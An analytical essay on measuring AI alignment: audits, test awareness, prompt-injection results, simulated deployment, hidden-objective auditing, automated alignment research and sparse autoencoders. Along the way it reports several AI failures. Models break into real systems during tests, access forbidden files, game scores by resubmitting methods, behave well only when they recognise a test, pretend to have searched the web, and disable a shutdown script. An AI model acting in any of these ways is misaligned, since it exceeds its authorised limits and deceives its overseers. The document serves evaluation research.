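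Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, and that many of them, though not all, cover behaviour it does not directly train for. A company could separate general improvement from improvement limited to the kinds of scenario that guided training by keeping back a set of scenarios on unrelated failures. Suppose a model's misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2% on the kinds of scenario that guided its training, but only from 10% to 7% on those kept back. Only 3 of the 8 points of improvement carried over, and that smaller figure is the better guide to how the model will behave in new situations.

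Results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, are harder to attribute to training for the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, professional attackers targeted agents using a web browser in 129 settings that the models had never seen in training, and a program checked whether each attack worked. With the extra safeguards turned off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. General capability does not explain the difference, since attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 but less than 1% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. This looks like real progress in resisting outside attackers, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do on its own initiative.

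The judge is another possible source of error. In the audit of Opus 5, the judge that decided what counted as misbehaviour was Mythos 5, a model from the same company with similar training. In the Mythos Preview audit, the trends were the same with either of two investigating models, and Anthropic found no sign that its models favoured themselves. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Having another company's model judge a sample of sessions would be an easy way to check for this bias.

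A single total can also hide changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models, but it was less honest under pressure than recent ones. When Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in every model except OpenAI's o3, which Leike remembers because it "lies a lot".

### Models that recognise a test

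Scores would also improve if newer models became better at recognising tests and behaved well only during them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported a warning sign in September 2025. During one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published the most detailed recent measurements in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in simulated ones built from real conversations, and in ordinary tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight.

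| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could almost always identify a test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It mentioned being tested much less often while working, so a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily think about it. But good behaviour on a scheming test is weaker evidence if more than a quarter of the records show the model thinking that it is being tested.

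We can estimate how much of an improvement might come from models recognising tests. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10% of audit sessions and a newer one in 4%, while the share of sessions that the model recognises as tests rises from 2% to 20%. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining sessions. In those, the rate fell from 10.2% (10 ÷ 98) to 5% (4 ÷ 80), so the real rate of misbehaviour roughly halved. Test recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the newer model recognised about 61% of the tests.

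That estimate holds only if the newer model is equally likely to recognise every session as a test. But it might recognise tests mostly in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave, because those look the most contrived. In that case, it might have misbehaved in all of the 20% of sessions it recognised if it had taken them for real use. Its true rate could then be as high as 24%, worse than the older model's.

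Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested has played a minor part in Anthropic's results. Before releasing Opus 4.5, his colleagues found and removed training data that was making the model much more aware of tests. The model became less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been suppressing a lot of bad behaviour, reducing it should have made the scores worse. This is good evidence, though removing the data may have changed the model in other ways, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

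Later measurements do not show a steady trend. Awareness was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but Opus 5 then mentioned its suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic does not know why. Opus 5 may have been less suspicious, or it may have written its suspicions down less often. The second is plausible, because when Anthropic examined the model's internal workings, it found cases where Opus 5 was thinking about a grader without saying so.

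### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with what a model does after release, and Anthropic's system cards allow a rough comparison. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on the audit but got around restrictions about as often in the company's internal use. Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 on the audit, and it probably got around restrictions less often. Neither case is strong evidence about whether the audit predicts behaviour in use, because these events are very rare and Anthropic had changed some of its safeguards between models.

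Williams and colleagues made a far larger comparison, covering about 1.3 million conversations and four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the new model's release, the team ran the same grader on its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its predictions before looking at the rates in real conversations, although it had changed part of the procedure after the model came out.

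OpenAI's usual tests include a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, barely better than chance, while results from the simulated conversations did so in 12. A company's reported improvement on difficult prompts would therefore be very weak evidence that the behaviour was becoming less common among its users.

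The simulation predicted actual rates fairly well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce an estimate of about 7 or 15. The worst error was a factor of about 20. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer, and the team predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 answers but later found 35.2. It traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Engineers may be able to remove these differences.

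Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's use than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. Even so, anyone who measures two models for a week each could easily mistake ordinary variation for progress.

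The same grader produced the forecasts and the real rates, so a lie it can't detect will be missing from both. OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it does not solve the problem of bounding very rare failures.

The main study left out coding agents, business customers and conversations with attached files. In a separate exercise, the team simulated 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent, with another AI model imitating the tools. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. In these tests GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, although newer models generally did better.

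Outsiders cannot normally repeat this work because only the company has the conversations. Using the public WildChat collection instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. These estimates are crude, but one that is wrong by a factor of two or three could still show that a company's claims were wrong by a factor of ten.

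### Failures that come with greater capability

Hubinger worried that some failures would appear only in more capable models. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this concern some support. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during another test. A less capable model could have been just as inclined to go beyond its task but done no damage, because it would have failed to break in.

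Anthropic published its "very low" rating for Opus 5 less than a week before it disclosed the incidents. The incidents show that its alignment tests could miss behaviour serious enough to change its view of the risk, though they involved other models and so do not show that the audit of Opus 5 was wrong. Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators had caught these cases and its internal evaluations had not. It admits that the audit has few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks, and that some behaviour is too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions. Agents increasingly work in groups and for long periods, conditions the audit barely covers.

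A later and milder incident shows how a failure can go unnoticed. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a closed environment that let it send code to an external compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its old records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Without that search, the failure would have been recorded only for Fable 5.1, making it look worse than Fable 5 by comparison.

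Greater capability can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing a side task without being noticed. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Suppose monitors record 8 acts of sabotage per million tasks by an older model and 5 per million by a newer one. If they catch 80% of the older model's sabotage but only 50% of the newer one's, both models actually commit 10 acts per million tasks.

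The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk is rising, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. The comparison between capabilities and alignment is difficult to test because the two have no common scale. He is right about the absence of a disaster if one would require abilities that earlier models lacked, since the safe use of those models is then weak evidence about whether it will happen.

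According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result, so this is some evidence that its tests can find failures and that a company will act on them. It also shows that a newer model does not automatically score better.

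But shelving bad models makes the trend among released ones look better than the trend in training. Suppose a company trains four models in a row, with 3, 6, 2 and 7 serious failures per 10,000 tasks, and releases only those with 4 or fewer. The public sees the rate fall from 3 to 2, although the last model trained was the worst. Anyone using these trends to judge an alignment method should ask for the results of every model trained with it, including unreleased ones.

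## Testing alignment methods on problems with known answers, and deciding when to stop

Trends among released models give only indirect evidence about an alignment method, because companies change many things between models. Researchers can judge a method more directly on test problems with known answers, such as models with a flaw planted for auditors to find. They can also withhold the correct answers during training and use them only to grade the result. Without a known answer, a team that finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method missed a flaw.

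The decision determines how closely results on the test problem must match results on the real one. A funder choosing between two auditing methods needs only their ranking to match, so that the method that finds more planted flaws also finds more natural ones. A laboratory that wants to rely on an audit needs the detection rate itself to match. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and an audit with no false alarms finds nothing. If the audit detects 80% of such flaws, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. If it detects 80% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, the chance falls only to about 15%.

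### Performance gap recovered

In weak-to-strong training, the weaker model that supplies the training signal stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced the idea by asking whether small models can supervise large ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers train three models:

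- **Weak supervisor:** a small model trained on correct answers.
- **Strong student:** a large model trained on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.
- **Strong ceiling:** a large model trained on correct answers.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

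If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the value is 12/20 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers.

Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). When a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a reward for confident predictions to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. The method did poorly at training reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer and are central to training on human feedback. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

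Researchers can calculate the measure only because they have the correct answers. With the same supervisor and student, a ceiling of 75% would give a value of 0.8, and a ceiling of 100% would give 0.3. For questions that people cannot answer, researchers can neither train the ceiling model nor score the other two models. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes the same difficulty. A high value on test problems is therefore evidence about a future system only if the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 resembles the gap between people and that system. It may not, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing could be unusually good at predicting its supervisors' mistakes, and so at learning to repeat them.

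Even a measurable ceiling is not always an upper limit. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a method that raised the share of the gap recovered from 7% to 120.5% on school mathematics problems, while the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the ceiling was about 80.4%. Because that gap is less than six points, each extra point of accuracy adds about 18 percentage points to the share recovered, so readers need the supervisor, student and ceiling scores as well as the ratio.

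The measure also counts all remaining errors equally. A student that recovers 0.6 of the gap might miss questions at random, or miss those its supervisor consistently got wrong. The consistent errors would be worse for safety, because a model could learn to exploit them.

Results may not carry over even to slightly different data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures altered in 19 ways, such as by blurring. In 11 of the 19, the strong model did worse than the weak model that had supervised it.

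### Searching for a planted aim

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a hidden reward-hacking objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) praises the experiment but notes that the researchers received a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to plant the objective, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. If an objective arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

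People also cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator and built models for it to examine. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

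The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was examining. In most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | Makes the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
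| User sampling, with a helper | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Forces the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Summarises earlier automated conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internal workings, but they did no better than ordinary chat without a helper model to write varied prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

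Some tools made results worse by distracting the investigator. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, apparently because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring.

Even the ranking of the tools did not carry over reliably from easy models to hard ones. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on invented documents. On models trained on example conversations and with the stronger method against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an aim of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, and they warn that a narrow, planted behaviour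 may be easier to find than one that arises more diffusely.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, and one correct guess counts as a success even if the other nine are wrong. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often the investigator reports a serious aim in a model that has none.

### Automated researchers on ten measurable failures

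Known answers also let AI systems do research with little supervision, since a program can grade each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again.

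A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The copies tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores. For example, a method that closed 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of three gaps scored the cube root of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.27, overall. A method that closed none of one gap scored zero overall, so it could not win by improving only the easy benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

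The automated researchers mitigated all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases they reduced the failure in open-ended conversations with an auditing agent. When the automated researchers optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, which is direct evidence that one safety benchmark is a poor target for training.

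For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the automated researchers did so repeatedly. Each automated result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Suppose every method has a true score of 0.30, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 150 scores would average about 0.38, while the best of four human ideas, each averaged over three training runs, would average about 0.32. The automated researchers would appear to win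 without having a better method. This bias does not explain the gains on the unseen benchmark, because the automated researchers were not selecting methods by that score.

The participants may also not have been the field's strongest people. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The search is cheap, since running five copies for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960 in model use, excluding graphics processors.

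Giving an automated researcher a human idea to start from did not improve its results. But every copy of the researcher had read papers written by people, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

Monitors confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues caution that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

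In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used an audit of the same ten failures to improve its data, so the result is little evidence about other failures.

### Whether gradable problems represent the rest

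Chen and colleagues chose failures that a benchmark could already measure. They say failures are harder to work on when nobody has discovered them, when they are too rare to measure, or when they appear only after an agent has worked for days. In these cases, an automated researcher may have no score to improve, or may wait so long for one that it can try only a few ideas.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a reason to expect a difference in kind. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard for people to check, such as whether a set of experiments supports a claim that a model is safe. An automated programme could make consistent mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Its conclusions would look convincing, so the developers would be confident in a model that was not aligned. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the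 research.

Gradable problems are still worth solving, because jailbreaks and deception do harm now. But solving them faster has a limited effect on the speed of the whole field. If half of alignment work is gradable and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. An additional human researcher would then be relatively more valuable in the other half. A funder impressed by automated research could therefore reasonably spend more on problems that AI cannot yet handle, such as building tests for failures that no existing test covers. Otherwise, automation will strengthen the tendency to work on problems where progress is easy to measure.

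### What a sparse autoencoder does

The recent history of sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, shows how researchers can expand a programme for years while measuring its success in a way that reveals little about its usefulness. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would like each number to stand for one idea, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving the concepts overlapping patterns. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described overcoming superposition as the foundation for the field's larger ambitions.

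A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the patterns. It rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of activations that the network has learned, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the present text. In a common version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

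where no f can be negative. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a pattern and try to say what it stands for, such as a programming language or a request for something illegal. If this worked well, they could read a model's concepts from its activations and perhaps notice a dangerous aim.

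Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check the dictionary directly. They mostly compared autoencoders by how accurately each reconstructed activations with a given number of active patterns. Suppose autoencoder A has a squared error of 2 and strengths totalling 10, while B has a squared error of 1 and strengths totalling 25. The quantity to minimise is the squared error plus λ times the total strength. When λ is 0.1, A scores 3 and B scores 3.5, so A is better. When λ is 0.05, A scores 2.5 and B scores 2.25, so B is better. Neither comparison shows which autoencoder would help someone find a hidden aim.

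### Google DeepMind's test and its decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, the tool should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data.

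Their baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few of the autoencoder's patterns to generalise better, because it would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using a single autoencoder pattern could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 patterns could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded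 information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Correcting these may have helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could give similar help with faulty data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that several promising results disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

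Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. They did not think their own experiment justified this by itself, so they also relied on other teams' poor results in probing, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. They kept the tool for exploratory work, and said they might return to the research if someone made significant progress on its main faults or found an important and tractable direction. Their judgement deserves some weight because they had invested heavily in the technique and had hoped it would succeed.

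### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team argued more broadly that interpretability researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. For example, researchers who want to identify hidden aims in powerful systems might try to extract a planted aim from a current model. The team advised researchers to choose a different task if success would not make them think they were closer to the goal. It thought it would have progressed much faster in 2024 with proxy tasks than by improving reconstruction.

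Google DeepMind gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to zero. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They found this activity by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Leike's view that such awareness played only a minor part in Anthropic's results. Weakening the activity might also have caused some of the misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but says researchers should check.

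Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test and still miss every model that lies without stating its intent.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gave a different view later that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers should still aim to fully understand how neural networks work. He compares present methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Future systems will probably be very different from today's, and people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

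Gao disagrees that this work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and measure how much its performance drops. They can also remove everything outside the circuit, the set of parts said to produce a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, but he sees progress on weaker ones. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they had trained to be simple, and the approach has not yet been shown to work on existing models.

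Critics in the discussion doubted that anyone could fully understand a system that has absorbed so much detail about the world. One wrote that if the aim is only to answer particular questions better, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. A defender of the ambitious approach replied that pragmatic methods may ultimately achieve less, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The defender would call a direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, even if its present results look very limited.

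Google DeepMind and Gao disagree less about what to fund than the titles of their publications suggest. Google DeepMind wants some researchers to keep trying to reverse-engineer models, and Gao accepts that the field needs good measurements. They mainly disagree about whether a measure such as circuit faithfulness is enough or a programme must also beat simpler methods at a practical task. Google DeepMind's stricter standard seems right for a funder making a large commitment to safety, but Gao's measures are reasonable evidence for a smaller one.

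### Where sparse autoencoders stand now

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results on sparse autoencoders mostly concern concepts that researchers had already chosen, such as harmful intent. For a known concept, collecting examples and training a probe is usually better. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Google DeepMind had earlier reached much the same conclusion.

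The auditing benchmark tests this role, since the investigator does not know the hidden behaviour in advance. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one group of models, they helped the investigator discover a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but text completion with a helper succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder found patterns related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests. The investigator failed to follow up this excellent clue, so a better investigator might get more from the tool.

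Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also raise doubts about what the dictionaries contain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built an artificial problem with known underlying features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The problem may not resemble a language model, but it has known answers, which earlier comparisons lacked. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that researchers may need a different basic unit for describing a model's internal workings, or methods that let people question a model in ordinary language.

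Interpretability research as a whole continues. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the pragmatic approach alone.

### A stopping procedure

The case suggests that a team should write down four things before it starts. The table shows what a team working on sparse autoencoders could have written in early 2024. The date and thresholds are invented.

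| To name in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, and three other tasks chosen with a sceptic |
| Simple baseline | A linear probe trained on the same activations, or the best cheap method for each task |
| Date | Six months from the start |
| Result that would change the decision | If the autoencoder loses to the baseline by more than 2 percentage points on three of the four tasks, move most of the staff to other work |

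The test should be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Google DeepMind's test of unfamiliar requests had 3,850 examples. If one method is right on 95% of them and another on 90%, the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a threshold of 2 points is reasonable.

Using several tasks makes it less likely that a good programme is abandoned because of one unlucky choice of task. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of being a major advance and is otherwise a minor one. A major advance would beat the baseline on 60% of fair tasks, and a minor one on 15%. One loss lowers the chance that the tool is a major advance to 32%, and four independent losses lower it to about 5%. Smith and colleagues reasoned in roughly this way. They thought no single negative result was strong evidence, but they found the lack of positive results worrying.

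Four losses are weaker evidence against a tool if the tasks have something in common. Probing for a known concept, removing known knowledge and steering towards a known behaviour all start with something the researcher has already identified, so the results show little about whether the tool can help discover something unknown. A team that wants to stop all work on a tool should test it on at least one task of the kind its defenders think it does best.

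Kantamneni and colleagues learned that the baseline needs as much care as the new method. Google DeepMind recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. When its team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the model's reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The team told it clearly that shutdown took priority, and it then always complied, so nobody had to examine its internal workings.

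Google DeepMind gives exploratory directions a two-week deadline. It advises researchers to review their progress with someone outside the project, and to extend a deadline no more than once if they still have no task that could validate their ideas. Funders usually need much longer periods, but they could also limit extensions. In practice, setting a deadline settles the dispute between Lakatos and Feyerabend about how long to wait before abandoning a research programme.

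### Whether the procedure kills slow programmes

A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that this way of thinking steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce more of the greatest breakthroughs, but still thinks too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it.

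A deadline is harmful when a good programme would probably miss it. The table uses invented figures to compare two programmes, each with a 20% chance of being good.

| | Experimental programme | Slow theoretical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good programme passes by the deadline | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a poor programme passes | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the programme is good if it passes | 60% | 33% |
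| Chance that it is good if it fails | 10% | 19% |

Failure halves the chance that the experimental programme is good, so a funder with untested alternatives should probably move the money. But failure is almost no evidence about whether the theoretical programme is good, so it would be a mistake to end that programme because of it. Before setting a deadline, a funder should therefore ask how likely a good programme is to meet it.

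A slow programme can have an easier milestone. If good theoretical programmes prove a result for a simplified case within three years 70% of the time, and poor ones do so 30% of the time, missing that milestone lowers the chance that the programme is good from 20% to about 10%. Gao thinks researchers could produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and this could be a milestone for his programme. He and a sceptic could agree on a deadline and a test of success.

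Some useful research would miss even a generous milestone. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, gives examples of studies of how models work that later led to better models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern) helped other researchers design new kinds of model. His examples are mostly gains in capability, so they are weak evidence that understanding models will eventually make them safer. But they show that a study's value may become clear only when somebody else finds a use for it.

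A funder can allow for this by reducing a programme instead of ending it. If a programme of 20 people misses its deadline, the funder might keep paying three of them, so that someone still understands the methods if the main obstacle disappears. It could also reserve a fixed share of its budget, perhaps 10%, for research with no practical task, and judge that research by whether people outside the programme use its results. For the rest of the budget, the funder should write down which result would restore full support as well as which would end it. Google DeepMind did this only in general terms when it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. If it had named a task and a score, the tool's defenders would know what they have to show.
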